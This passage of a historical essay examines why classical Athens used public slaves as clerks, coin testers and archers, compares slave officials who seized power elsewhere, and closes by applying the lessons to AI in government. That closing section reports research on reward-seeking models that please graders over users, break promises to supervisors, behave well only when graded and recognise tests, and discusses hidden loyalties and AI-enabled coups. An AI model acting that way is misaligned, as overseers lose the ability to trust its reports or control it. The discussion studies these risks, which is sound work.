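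Demont adds that the same question divided liberals in nineteenth-century Britain. In 1853 the philosopher John Stuart Mill praised the daily business of Athens for giving its citizens "a course of political education". By 1866 he was calling for government by "a specially trained and experienced Few". Athenian democracy trained citizens to judge public questions but had no separate training for administrators, so those who needed technical skills had to learn them elsewhere or on the job.

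According to a review in Books and Ideas (2025), Ismard's later book with the philosopher Arnaud Macé, *La Cité et le nombre* (2024), argues that skills of sorting and classifying were widespread among citizens and made it possible to reorganise the whole citizen body in 508/7 BCE. In that reorganisation, the politician Cleisthenes replaced the four old tribes and laid the foundations of the democracy. If Ismard and Macé are right, a lack of skill among citizens does not explain why the Athenians gave lists and accounts to slaves. Testing silver was different, since it took long practice.

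The free clerks are a further problem for Ismard, because they show that citizens could do administrative work without endangering the democracy. Demont also doubts that the citizen secretaries' supervision of the archive was only a formality. But the rule against serving the same magistracy twice as under-secretary suggests that the Athenians let slave clerks stay in a post while expecting free clerks to move on. They seem to have avoided letting a citizen control one part of the administration for long, with exceptions such as Nicomachus. Ismard's thesis is most convincing in this limited form, although it depends on a rule known only from one hostile speech.

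This explanation also covers only some public slaves, since many did unskilled work. Athens had many free craftsmen, so it had no general policy of leaving skilled work to slaves.

### Distrust, contempt and the whip

Green prefers a less philosophical explanation, which is that Athenian politicians expected their rivals to cheat. People suspected Cleisthenes of drawing the boundaries of the city's new local districts to favour his own family, and Green thinks they were probably right. No faction would have wanted a rival's friends to run the mint or look after the records, but slaves belonged to no faction.

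Distrust explains why the Athenians might have wanted a public slave beside Androtion when he collected taxes. It also fits the use of slaves as archers, since a citizen who commanded them for long would have alarmed the others. But Green links the origin of public slavery to Cleisthenes, and there is no evidence that the system existed so early. The archers, the earliest large group of public slaves on record, probably date from around the middle of the fifth century. By then, selection by lot and audits already limited what a dishonest magistrate could do, although they did not end the distrust among Athenians.

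Green also argues that the Athenians, above all the upper classes, despised technical and clerical work, so citizens who cared about their status would not have applied for it. He therefore thinks Ismard is wrong to say that using public slaves protected the democracy from ambitious experts, because experts were too despised to be a threat.

Green's main example comes from Xenophon's *Memorabilia*, a collection of conversations with Socrates. Socrates asks Glaucon, a young aristocrat with political ambitions, whether he has studied the city's revenues. Glaucon swears that he has not, and Green takes him to be insulted by the question. The story can also support the opposite conclusion. Socrates asks about revenue and the grain supply because he assumes that a man who wants to lead the city should know about them.

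Contempt did not keep people out of power either. Green himself describes Cleon, a leading politician of the 420s, as one of the aggressive businessmen who rose in imperial Athens. Aeschines went from under-secretary to ambassador. If a former clerk could rise that far, the Athenians might have had some reason to fear a permanent clerk who was also a citizen. Contempt is a good explanation for why rich men avoided such jobs, but a weaker one for the many poorer citizens who worked for a living and might have welcomed regular pay.

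Green's last reason is that officials could flog slaves. He thinks the city offered skilled slaves an unusually comfortable life but no prospect of freedom or of advancing their families. A dishonest slave risked a whipping and the loss of his position for little gain.

The coin tester's law supports part of this, but it prescribed whipping only for absence and breaches of procedure, and it did not mention dismissal. The threat of whipping could deter misconduct that officials could see, but it would have done less to deter an archive slave who took a bribe and then said he could not find a document.

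Athenian courts could also ruin a dishonest magistrate or put him to death, but flogging a slave was faster because officials could order it without a full trial. The penalty also did not depend on whether the slave owned anything.

### How honest the slaves were

Green finds it remarkable how little evidence there is of dishonesty among public slaves, and calls their reputation for uprightness "hardly surprising". But the lack of evidence is a weak basis for concluding that they were honest. Most of what we know about Athenian corruption comes from court speeches in which politicians attacked each other, and no politician could ruin a rival by prosecuting an archive clerk. If the conveners of the People flogged a tester for taking bribes, they had no reason to record it on stone.

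The penalties in the laws about coin testers and weights suggest that Athenians expected some misconduct. The stories of Tryphon's altered documents and of the executioner who wanted money for the hemlock don't establish how common dishonesty was, and the second may be invented. Together with the laws, though, they are a reason not to claim that public slaves were generally honest.

The evidence for what Athenians believed about public slaves is better than the evidence for how those slaves behaved. Green quotes Ismard's view that a public slave "appeared less likely to succumb to corruption" than a citizen. Demosthenes evidently expected jurors to share this belief when he attacked Androtion. The Athenians may have been right, but too few cases survive to compare slaves with citizens.

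### Disgrace and pollution

Citizens may have left some jobs to slaves because they found the work shameful or feared religious pollution. This may partly explain why slaves served as executioners and removed corpses, and perhaps why they served as archers, who had to handle citizens as if they were slaves. Fear of pollution cannot explain why slaves tested coins or filed decrees.

For clerks, the disgrace may have come partly from the use of slaves itself. Kamen (2009), in *Servile Invective in Classical Athens*, finds that speakers in court very often claimed or hinted that their opponents had been slaves or had slave parents. A citizen who did the same work as public slaves gave his enemies an easy insult, as Nicomachus did. Once slaves were doing a job, citizens had another reason to avoid it, so the arrangement would have tended to continue whatever had started it.

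The Athenians did not, however, treat public slaves as too degraded for honourable work. On Delos, they appointed a public slave as priest of the god Serapis for two consecutive years between 139 and 137 BCE, although Greeks normally expected a priest to be an honourable man. The reasons are unknown, but Ismard suggests that Athens was taking temporary control of the shrine, perhaps before giving the priesthood to citizens. The appointment is hard to explain if the Athenians thought a public slave would disgrace any office he held.

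The boundary between slaves' and free men's work could also shift. Demont mentions a complaint in an edict, cited by the specialist in inscriptions Louis Robert, that free men were doing jobs meant for public slaves. Some free people evidently wanted this work.

### Cities that were not democracies

If public slavery existed to protect democracy, it should have been most common in democracies. Jones quotes Ismard as saying that slavery "was the price to be paid for direct democracy". rpdroit's *« La Cité et ses esclaves », de Paulin Ismard*, a review of a later book, quotes the broader conclusion that slavery and the political freedom we call democracy were closely linked.

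But public slaves also worked in cities with very different governments. Tlos, Akmonia and the cities of Bithynia used them under the Roman Empire. The Roman Republic also had them, although a small group of noble families dominated its politics. Hunt thinks Ismard combines evidence from different periods and governments too freely. That evidence also weakens Ismard's argument, because it shows that a city could find public slaves useful without a democracy like that of Athens.

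Ismard's appeal to democratic ideology may partly explain the skilled public slaves in Greek cities under Roman rule. Many of these cities kept their assemblies, and Hermogenes' job at Akmonia was to count an assembly's votes. The ideal of a self-governing community could have lasted after ordinary citizens had lost most of their power. But a simpler feature these cities and the Roman Republic shared with Athens is that their leading magistrates usually served for a year. This rotation explains the spread of skilled public slaves better than democratic ideology does.

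Democracy may still have increased the need for expert help at Athens, where so many inexperienced men held office. Democracy's effect is hard to measure because the city's wealth, empire and supply of slaves were all growing while it developed.

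## Slave officials who took power in other states

In several other states, slaves or former slaves came to rule. Most had served a single ruler and usually got their chance when he died. Athens and other cities changed their officials every year, which can explain why they wanted slaves who stayed in their posts, but not why those slaves never came to rule.

### Two tyrants' servants

The earliest Greek examples are Maiandrios of Samos and Mikythos of Rhegium. Hunt reports that Ismard counts both as slaves who ran the government for tyrants, though it is doubtful whether either man was a slave when he held power. Ismard also thinks tyranny created some of the administrative work that public slaves later took over.

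Maiandrios was secretary to Polycrates, who ruled the island of Samos until about 522 BCE. A Persian governor named Oroites lured Polycrates to the mainland with a promise of treasure. Maiandrios went ahead to inspect it. According to Herodotus, Oroites had filled eight chests with stones and laid gold on top, and Maiandrios was deceived. Polycrates followed, and Oroites killed him.

Polycrates had left Maiandrios in charge of Samos. Herodotus writes (*Histories* 3.142) that Maiandrios built an altar to Zeus the Liberator, called the citizens together and offered them political equality. In return he wanted six talents from Polycrates' fortune and a priesthood for himself and his descendants. Telesarchos, a leading citizen, answered that Maiandrios was unfit to rule anyway and should account for the money he had handled.

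Maiandrios decided that if he gave up power, someone else would become tyrant. Herodotus says that he withdrew to the fortress, sent for his opponents one by one as if to show them the accounts, and put them in chains. When Maiandrios fell ill, his brother killed the prisoners, hoping to take power himself. The Persians eventually arrived to install Polycrates' brother. Maiandrios escaped through a secret passage under the fortress and fled by sea, leaving another brother to attack the Persians with the mercenaries.

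He was probably a free man. Herodotus gives his father's name and introduces him as a Samian. Telesarchos called him a man "of mean birth" and would surely have called him a slave if he could have.

Mikythos is more likely to have been a slave. He served Anaxilas, the tyrant of Rhegium in southern Italy and of Messene across the strait in Sicily. When Anaxilas died in 476 BCE, he left Mikythos to govern for his sons, who were still children. Mikythos governed for about nine years. He founded a colony and made the men of Rhegium fight for their ally Tarentum in a war that killed 3,000 of them.

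Diodoros, a historian of the first century BCE, says that the ruler of Syracuse urged Anaxilas' grown sons to demand an account from their guardian, Mikythos. Mikythos gathered their father's friends and gave such an honest account that the sons regretted asking and begged him to go on governing. He refused, loaded his belongings on to a boat and retired to Tegea in Greece. Herodotus, writing earlier, says in book seven of the *Histories* that Mikythos was forced to leave, so Diodoros may have embellished the story.

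The *Histories* call Mikythos an *oiketēs*, which usually meant a household slave but could mean another member of the household. The *Description of Greece*, by the second-century CE traveller Pausanias, calls him a slave and steward. But Pausanias also reports that Mikythos dedicated statues with inscriptions in which he gave his father's name and claimed Rhegium and Messene as his home cities. A slave would hardly have described himself this way, so Mikythos was presumably free by then and may never have been a slave.

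### The Mamluks of Egypt

The Mamluks, who seized power in Egypt in 1250, had certainly been slaves, and the Arabic word *mamlūk* means "owned". Muslim rulers had used slave soldiers since the ninth century, and al-Salih Ayyub, who became sultan of Egypt in 1240, bought them in large numbers. Some of his relatives ruled rival states in Syria, and he did not trust his free troops to stay loyal. Most of his recruits were Kipchak Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, where the Scythians had once lived.

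Traders sold Mamluks as boys. Instructors taught them Islam and trained them for years to ride and to fight with lance and bow. Their master then normally freed them and gave them a horse and weapons, so a trained Mamluk was legally a freedman. He had no family in Egypt, and his strongest ties were to his master and to the comrades who had trained under the same master. Al-Salih housed his best regiment, perhaps 800 to 1,000 men, on an island in the Nile.

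In 1249 Louis IX of France invaded Egypt on crusade. Al-Salih died that November. His widow Shajar al-Durr, who had been a slave herself, kept his death secret while the army held off the crusaders. Early in 1250 al-Salih's son Turanshah arrived from northern Mesopotamia with his followers. He gave them posts that the Mamluks thought were theirs, and in May a group of Mamluks killed him and put Shajar al-Durr on the throne. Within three months she married the Mamluk commander Aybak and gave up the throne to him. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

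The Mamluks had been loyal to al-Salih but not to his son. They took power without inherited posts, since their regiment was only about ten years old. Later Mamluks kept buying boys to fill the ranks. Their own sons were born free and mostly could not join on the same terms, although several sultans left the throne to a son.

### Royal slaves in Kano and other African kingdoms

Rulers in much of Africa had similar reasons for using slaves. Klein (2009), in *Slavery and the Early State in Africa*, explains that a king's most dangerous rivals were his own brothers and sons. A large harem was a sign of power, so a successful king had many sons. Slaves had no claim to the throne and depended on the king for everything.

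A few slave officials did take power. In medieval Mali, a slave or former slave briefly usurped power. Klein also describes a king of the Mangbetu, in what is now the north-eastern Congo, who relied so heavily on his slaves that his sons killed him. The king's most important slave commander avenged him and founded a rival dynasty.

In Kano, a city in what is now northern Nigeria, slave officials became very powerful without taking the throne. In the fifteenth century its ruler Muhammad Rumfa gave eunuchs posts in the treasury, tax collection, warfare and the execution of criminals, much the same range of work that public slaves did in Athens. He gave other important posts to slaves who were not eunuchs. Between 1804 and 1808 a religious war created the Sokoto Caliphate, a large Muslim empire, and Kano became one of its emirates. The emirate's royal slaves held administrative and military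 posts, and their influence grew over the rest of the century.

The standard study of these men is *Paradoxes of Power* by the historian Sean Stilwell, who calls them "Mamluks" for comparison, though nobody in Kano did. He argues that they built networks of relatives and used court politics to improve their position, rather than trying to become free. Offices became hereditary in slave families. His article *Power, Honour and Shame* (2011) traces how the elite first valued royal slaves because they were outsiders without honour, but the slaves over time developed their own system of honour and status.

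Some of this evidence is open to question. Royal slaves seldom appear in written sources of the period, so Stilwell relied on colonial records and on interviews with people who hold titled offices in Kano today. These officeholders may remember past officials as grander than they were.

In Kano, slave officials could dominate the court without becoming emir. The rival claimants in the civil war of the 1890s were princes. Klein retells Stilwell's story of Allah Bar Sarki, a slave official in the early colonial period whom the British insisted on promoting to *waziri*, a post normally reserved for nobles. Many free officials would not work with him, and when he began to gather followers and ignore the emir, the British resident agreed to demote him. He then had to appear in public wearing only a slave's loincloth instead of his fine robes.

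### How a ruler's servants become rulers

The French anthropologist Claude Meillassoux coined the word "anceocracy" for the rule of servants. As Ismard describes the process, a king who wants to be free of his relatives gives power to slaves, because they have no family in whose name they could claim it and because he can take back whatever he gives them. But the slaves gain wealth and rank at court and start passing these on to their children. Their families grow to resemble the noble families the king was trying to avoid. Eventually the slaves form a body with its own interests and may be able to take over the state.

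This account of how slaves took power describes Kano well up to the last step. It does not fit Egypt, where the first generation of al-Salih's Mamluks seized power. Stilwell disputes Meillassoux's view that slaves were by definition outsiders without kin, and the slave families in Kano support his objection. But the objection weakens that definition more than it weakens the account of how slaves took power, which depends on their acquiring kin.

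Slaves could gain power without weakening their ruler. Ismard notes that in Tunis the authority of the beys, the local rulers, could grow along with the private power of their Mamluks. In the sixteenth century the Ottoman sultans even married princesses to their slaves, though the husbands did not become full members of the royal family.

Inherited posts therefore seem to explain how slaves became hard to remove, but sudden seizures of the throne depended more on weapons and a succession crisis.

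### The same conditions at Athens

The table leaves out the usurper in Mali, because Klein gives no details about how he took power.

| Case | Master | Opening for a takeover | Armed force | Posts kept in families | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maiandrios, probably free | Polycrates | Polycrates killed abroad | Mercenaries and a fortress | None known | Ruled until the Persians came |
| Mikythos, perhaps a slave | Anaxilas | Heirs still children | The city's troops | None known | Governed for about nine years, then left |
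| Mamluks of Egypt | Al-Salih | Death in wartime, unpopular heir | Elite regiment | Not at first | Took the throne |
| Mangbetu commander | The king | King killed by his sons | Slave soldiers | None known | Founded a dynasty |
| Royal slaves of Kano | The emir | Disputed succession in the 1890s | Some held military posts | Yes | Gained influence, but not the throne |
| Athenian clerks | The citizens | Oligarchic coups of 411 and 404 BCE | None | One possible case | No attempt known |
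| Scythian archers | The citizens | The same coups | Whips and probably bows | None known | No attempt known |

The Athenian clerks had no weapons. They usually worked alone under different boards, so they had no common leader. The accounts from Eleusis mention an overseer of public slaves, but as far as we know he was in charge only there. Hunt reports Ismard's observation that public slaves did not usually fight in wars or develop a common identity. Royal slaves elsewhere did both, and often grew powerful as a result.

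Without anything written by the slaves themselves, it is hard to prove that they lacked a common identity. The Council's slaves sat together in the theatre and received honours together, so they may well have thought of themselves as a group. But any such group would have been small, and it had no control over the slaves who worked elsewhere.

Athens also made it hard for a family to keep a post, because it bought most of its public slaves and voted on who should do some of the jobs. A slave could have trained his son but could not leave him the post. The younger Demetrius at the shrine of Asclepius is the only likely case of a son doing his father's work.

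Above all, the clerks had no single master whose death could leave them in charge, since the Assembly went on meeting when individual citizens died. They also had no fortress in which to lock up the men who came to check their accounts, as Maiandrios had done.

Athens came closest to a gap in power in 411 and 404, when oligarchs overthrew the democracy. Both times, citizens took over. The historian Thucydides describes how the Four Hundred walked into the Council house in 411 with hidden daggers and 120 young men to help them. He mentions no public slave who resisted them or tried to profit from the confusion.

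### Why the archers never seized the city

The Scythian archers were an armed corps in the middle of Athens, so it is harder to explain why they never took power. Like the Mamluks, they were foreigners with no relatives in the city. They may also have lived together, if the late sources about their quarters are right.

The biggest difference was probably that Athenian citizens were soldiers themselves. Thucydides has Pericles count 13,000 heavy infantry available for campaigns in 431 BCE, not including the men on garrison duty. Three hundred archers might have captured the Council house, but they could not have held the city for long, and even a thousand would have struggled. In Egypt, the Mamluks were among the sultan's best troops, and most of the people they later ruled had no military training.

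The archers' commanders also changed too often to win the kind of personal loyalty that al-Salih had won from his Mamluks. The archers had less to defend as well, since none is known to have been promoted. A Mamluk could rise to command an army, and Turanshah threatened the careers that men had already made under his father, al-Salih. If the Thirty's whip-bearers were slaves, they also seem to have worked for the men in power rather than for themselves.

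The archers' obedience may also need no special explanation, because many slave armies never took power. Klein describes slave regiments stationed around the capital of Dar Fur, in what is now Sudan, and a standing army in Songhai, on the Niger, that was probably made up largely of slaves. He does not report that either force seized the throne. The archers served for perhaps seventy years, which is too short a time to show that they would never have seized power. A failed plot might also have left no trace, although it is hard to believe that every source would have ignored a successful one.

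These are only a few cases, and most of them are well known because a servant came to power. They also come from very different societies, so they cannot show which condition mattered most. The most likely reason Athens's public slaves never took power is that the clerks lacked the means, while the archers faced too many armed citizens and had no single master to replace.

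## What the Athenian case suggests about government by AI systems

Governments have started to give clerical and expert work to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and few citizens can check that work. The Athenians had a similar problem with their public slaves. No historian seems to have compared the two in print, so any lesson for AI is an inference from the Athenian evidence. Comai (2020), in *Lessons (?) on democracy from ancient Athens*, considered whether the public slaves' reputation for honesty held a lesson for the present, and found none.

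### Athens in arguments about machines

In the *Politics*, Aristotle says that masters would not need slaves if a shuttle could weave by itself and a plectrum could play the harp without a musician. Some readers take this to mean that slavery would end only if something impossible happened. *Did the Greeks Believe in Their Robots?* argues that Aristotle thought such machines were possible, and that Athenians could imagine a robot because they already had slaves as a model. On either reading, his remark is about weaving and music and does not cover a slave whose judgement citizens had to accept.

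*Automated Athens* (Kennerly, 2026) describes how enthusiasts for automation in the mid-twentieth century also appealed to Athens. They hoped machines would take over the work that craftsmen, slaves and women had done there, so that everyone would have time for creative and communal life. Kennerly is critical of this appeal. Another difficulty with it is that Athens's public slaves did part of the work of government as well as the drudgery. Automating work such as weaving may give citizens more time for politics, but a machine that keeps the accounts or judges bids for public contracts takes over some of the governing.

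The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas argues in *The classical key to the AI revolution*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, that a democracy should keep its experts "on tap, not on top". Athens mostly did this. Shipbuilders, for example, advised the Assembly, and the citizens decided. The coin tester was an exception, because sellers had to accept his verdict. An AI system that ranked bids would have similar authority if officials always had to follow its ranking.

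### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an animated figure called Diella as the world's first AI minister. The Journal's *Albania appoints 'corruption-free' AI-generated 'minister' to oversee public tenders* reported that Diella would make all decisions on public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts. Rama promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible".

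Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported in February 2026 that it was still a chatbot. An IT expert told Shehu there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella uses, was suing the government for a million euros. She said she had agreed only to their use on the portal for one year, and the government said her claim had no basis.

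By then the agency that runs e-Albania and developed Diella was itself under investigation for corruption. In December 2025 a court had placed senior agency officials under house arrest. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that prosecutors accused officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. The director and deputy director faced charges, but prosecutors had not yet indicted anyone. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

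In November 2026 Rama presented a new procurement system. In a speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said that Diella would assemble a file on each business from more than forty public registers and oversee technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. But he added that the government was only now ready to start building the system, and that people would still make the decisions. The economy minister had earlier set a target of the following autumn, apparently autumn 2027, for bringing AI into procurement, according to the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. A second virtual assistant, called Gjoni, is also due to join Diella, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

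Albania has therefore backed away from its 2025 promise, and it cannot yet show whether AI makes tenders more honest. Rama also said the share of procedures without open competition fell from 31 percent in 2012 to 2.4 percent last year. If his figures are right, ordinary reforms produced this drop before AI had any real part in tenders.

Other digital tools are closer to decisions. Tasioulas mentions software that assesses a defendant's risk for bail hearings, and Pol.is, a platform that Taiwan's government has used to consult large numbers of citizens. If judges routinely follow a bail score, it has much the same force as a coin tester's verdict.

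The promise about Diella resembles a common claim about Athenian public slaves. Comai repeats the claim that for two centuries corruption was "all but non-existent" in the Athenian bureaucracy, although the surviving sources are far too thin to establish this. In both cases people trusted a worker who stood outside politics and seemed to have little to gain by cheating. But in Albania the people accused are those who ran the agency. As with Androtion's gold crowns, even an honest record-keeper does not protect against corruption if officials can decide when to use one.

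### Checking work that few people can do

A citizen who could not test silver could still see the bronze core of a coin the tester had cut. Several other Athenian procedures left evidence that people without special skill could inspect. The table pairs four of them with checks a government could apply to an AI system that examines bids.

| Athenian check | What it could expose | Possible check on an AI system |
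|---|---|---|
| The tester cut a condemned coin | The metal inside | Show a rejected bidder the document or figure that failed |
| The city kept copies of its standard measures in four places | An altered measure | Run the same bid through systems from different suppliers |
| The Receivers cancelled debts in front of the Council | A cancellation without a payment | Keep a log that auditors and bidders can read |
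| Attendants laid out the ballots on a board | A false count | Publish each bid's marks on every criterion |

These checks work best on simple facts. If a bidder has left out a tax certificate, anyone can see that it is missing once someone points it out, just as anyone can see a coin's bronze core once it is exposed. Whether a proposed bridge will last fifty years is harder to check, like debased silver, which looks the same all the way through. An official would need an engineer to judge the answer.

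A system can also reach correct answers by a bad method. Tasioulas describes one that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the pictures. Another system, Lex Machina, predicts the outcome of American patent cases as accurately as a top lawyer, but it relies on facts such as the names of the judge and the lawyers. Relying on such facts would be a serious danger in procurement. A system trained on past tenders could learn which firms usually win and reproduce old favouritism, and it would look accurate when compared with past awards.

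Officials could check whether an AI system favours a company by submitting the same bid under two company names and seeing whether the marks changed. They could repeat the test thousands of times, which no magistrate could have done with a slave who tested coins, because the slave would soon have noticed. AI systems sometimes recognise tests too, so a good result would not be conclusive.

Losing bidders provide another check, since they have a strong incentive to look for mistakes. In Albania, someone may have tried to remove this check through intimidation, which better software would not have prevented. IntelliNews reports that prosecutors suspect a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death in 2025 to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders.

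*AI Ethics with Aristotle* (Ober and Tasioulas 2024) proposes a new right to a human decision, which would bar AI systems from making certain decisions and let people opt out of others or appeal against them. Nikophon's coinage law provided no appeal against the tester's verdict. But an appeal to the conveners of the People would have achieved little, because they knew no more about silver than the seller did. A human decision has the same weakness if the official can judge the case only by consulting the system again. Whoever hears the appeal needs the relevant skill or access to an independent expert.

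### Influence without a vote

Public slaves had no vote, yet new magistrates depended on what men like Opsigonos told them. Rama has given an assurance that people will make the decisions, but an AI system could still influence them in the same way. Suppose it drafts the specifications for a contract to supply school computers and requires a certificate that only one company holds. An official still makes the decision, but has only one bid to consider. Single bids are already common without AI. By Rama's figures, 23 percent of Albanian public contracts in 2025 attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3 percent in the European Union.

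In Athens, citizens controlled the equivalent stage of decision-making. The Council decided what went before the Assembly, and there is no evidence in the sources that public slaves helped draft proposals.

Tasioulas would allow AI further into politics than this. He suggests that it could adapt information to each citizen's way of learning, circulate alternative proposals and measure how strongly people respond to them. He hopes this would make direct participation possible in a large modern state, which has too many citizens to meet in one place. It might, but whoever controls which proposals people see has much of the power that the Council had. He also suggests using AI to draw a random sample of citizens to set the agenda. This is closer to Athenian practice, because the selected citizens would decide on the proposals themselves.

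### Training in place of the whip

Nobody can flog an AI system as Athenian officials could flog a coin tester, and Tasioulas argues that nobody can hold it responsible as they can a human judge. Developers instead shape its behaviour through training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores its attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

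This method can teach a model to please the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They trained two copies of each version on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. In one copy's documents, graders preferred one style of programming and the user or developer preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks and measured the difference:

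grader gap = (how often the model uses a style when graders prefer it) − (how often it uses the same style when graders prefer the opposite)

If the first copy used the style in 70 percent of its answers and the second in 30 percent, the gap would be 40 percentage points. A model that followed the user against the grader would have a negative gap.

The gap tended to grow from early versions to late ones. It stayed small when the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and developers. Training had apparently made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

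The researchers also tested honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on what behaviour it had learned graders reward. This made much less difference to the early version.

Højmark and colleagues used versions of o3 that had not had safety training, so their results do not establish how the released model behaves. They checked that their method measured what they intended by using it on two models that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat for reward. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in the first model and much less in the second, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

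The whip had a similar limit, since it mainly deterred misconduct that officials were likely to notice. A model that seeks reward may likewise behave well only when it expects to be graded. Højmark and colleagues add that training against bad behaviour may not fix this, because the model may instead learn more about what graders reward. Training could in principle achieve more than flogging because it changes the model itself and might make it honest when nobody is checking, but developers cannot yet do this reliably.

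Athens whipped public slaves, but it also fined citizen officials for misconduct. Punishing officials is the easiest part of the Athenian system to apply to AI, because it punishes people rather than software. Albanian prosecutors, for example, have charged two agency officials and two owners of technology companies. A government would lose this protection if it let its officials blame the software for a corrupt tender.

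### Many copies of one model

Athenian clerks mostly worked alone under different boards, which made it hard for them to act together. If a government used copies of one AI model in fifty offices and the copies could not communicate, they would not be an organised corps like the Scythian archers. But they would be less independent than the clerks, because they would all have had the same training and would tend to make the same mistakes. A bidder who found wording that fooled one copy could use it in every office, whereas a forger whose coin fooled the tester in the Agora still had to get it past another man at Piraeus.

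The same problem applies to loyalty. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that someone could build an AI system with a hidden loyalty to one person, and that a whole AI workforce could descend from a few such systems. These systems could also pass the loyalty on to any successors they designed. Fifty clerks whom the city had bought from different traders would have been very unlikely to share a secret loyalty to one person.

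*al-Mamluk Takeover*, an online essay, compares AI with the Mamluks of Egypt. It describes their coup as a failure of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. The comparison is most useful for the later period, when the Mamluks controlled the recruitment and training of their own successors, because this resembles Forethought's concern about AI systems that build other AI systems.

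The essay is partly a joke, and a footnote advises anyone who concludes that using AI agents is like owning slave soldiers to "touch grass". It also exaggerates in saying that the Mamluks obeyed perfectly while quietly gathering power, since the regiment that led the coup was only about ten years old. The regiment's members were defending their careers, and it is uncertain whether an AI system would have anything comparable to defend. Højmark and colleagues leave open whether a reward-seeking model pursues approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal.

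Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This remedy is weaker if the suppliers trained their models on much the same data, since the models could then share a flaw.

### Obedient enforcers after a coup

The attendants who seized Theramenes under the Thirty obeyed whoever held office, so their obedience protected the democracy only while democrats were in charge.

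Forethought argues that AI would make this danger greater. Even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants, and some of them may refuse an order. Replacing them with AI systems that obey one leader would remove that check. The Athenian evidence suggests that the check was never very reliable in individual cases. The attendant who told Socrates to drink the hemlock wept, but he still gave the order. The check works better on a large scale, because a leader who needs thousands of people to cooperate can fail even if most of them obey.

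Athens recovered its democracy because exiled citizens could fight their way back. Forethought warns that drones and robots could replace soldiers entirely, and that strikes would lose their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs. Citizens would then lose the advantage that probably did most to keep the archers from ruling Athens. The warning concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development, and the worst cases also require armies to have adopted such systems widely.

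Forethought proposes that AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. This rule would have been hard to apply in 404 BCE. The Eleven were the proper officials to carry out an execution, and they had an order from the government in power. An attendant who wanted to obey the law would have had to decide whether that government was legitimate. Forethought admits that it is unclear what an AI system should do when rival authorities disagree about what is legal.

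Another proposal is that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. This is closer to Athenian practice, since command of the archers passed to a new group of councillors about every five weeks. It also has the advantage of not depending on the enforcers' judgement.

### The city or a company

Athens owned its public slaves outright, but it is less clear who owns Diella. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the state agency created it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Bisha's lawsuit also names a private company that helped produce the avatar. The government controls the service but probably does not own the underlying model, so it may depend on a foreign company for changes, repairs and continued access.

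If Athens had hired its coin tester from a banker, the banker could have raised the price or taken the man back, and he might have told him to be lenient with coins from his own bank. Ismard suspects that a similar worry lay behind the sale of confiscated slaves. A government should likewise ask what its AI supplier wants.

A government might be able to use the method that Højmark and colleagues devised to test whether a model sides with its supplier when the supplier and the state want different things. Højmark's team trained three models to favour the user, the grader or OpenAI's leaders, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified which authority each model favoured. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), notes that researchers could use the same approach to measure other dispositions. To run this test, the government would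 have to train its own copies of the model, which not every supplier would allow.

Tasioulas thinks power has already moved from governments to technology companies. When a company decides what people may post online, or designs a tool that courts use for bail, it sets standards that others have to live by. He wants the people affected to have a say in such decisions, which would give citizens some control over systems that the state does not own. He criticises Meta for leaving its human rights standards to a board of about two dozen experts.

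Public ownership would not be enough by itself. The Albanian agency belongs to the state, but its leaders face charges. Besides owning its slaves, Athens rotated and audited the magistrates who supervised them.

### The wrong done to public slaves

Public slaves were human beings owned by the city, whose officials could flog them or have them tortured. In a 2021 talk on servitude and AI, Ober began with the most obvious wrong, a master who whips or sexually exploits a servant. A clerk with regular pay and a seat in the theatre was also wronged, even if nobody ever hit him, because other people owned him. No benefit to Athenian democracy justifies owning people.

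People disagree about whether an AI system can be wronged. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its Claude models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. If Suleyman is right, a government could have skilled staff who stay for years and belong to no faction without enslaving anyone, which was the worst feature of the Athenian system. The problems of control would remain. If he is wrong, the government might also repeat part of the injustice of Athenian slavery.

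No Athenian could have had this doubt about a public slave, since the threat of fifty lashes worked only because the man would feel them. Yet Aristotle argued that some people were slaves by nature. Ober and Tasioulas call this argument "profoundly mistaken" and treat it as a warning against using beings with human-like intellectual abilities as instruments. They still recommend treating AI systems as "intelligent tools", because they think these systems lack human consciousness, understanding and autonomy.

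Their two positions are consistent only if they are right about what AI systems lack. They expected this to remain true for the foreseeable future, but they were writing in 2024, and AI systems have become much more capable since. Greater ability does not establish that a system can suffer, but it makes relying on a judgement from 2024 riskier, especially for companies and governments that profit from treating AI as a tool. But Tasioulas points out that companies also have a commercial reason to make their products seem more human than they are, by calling them "assistants" or "friends".
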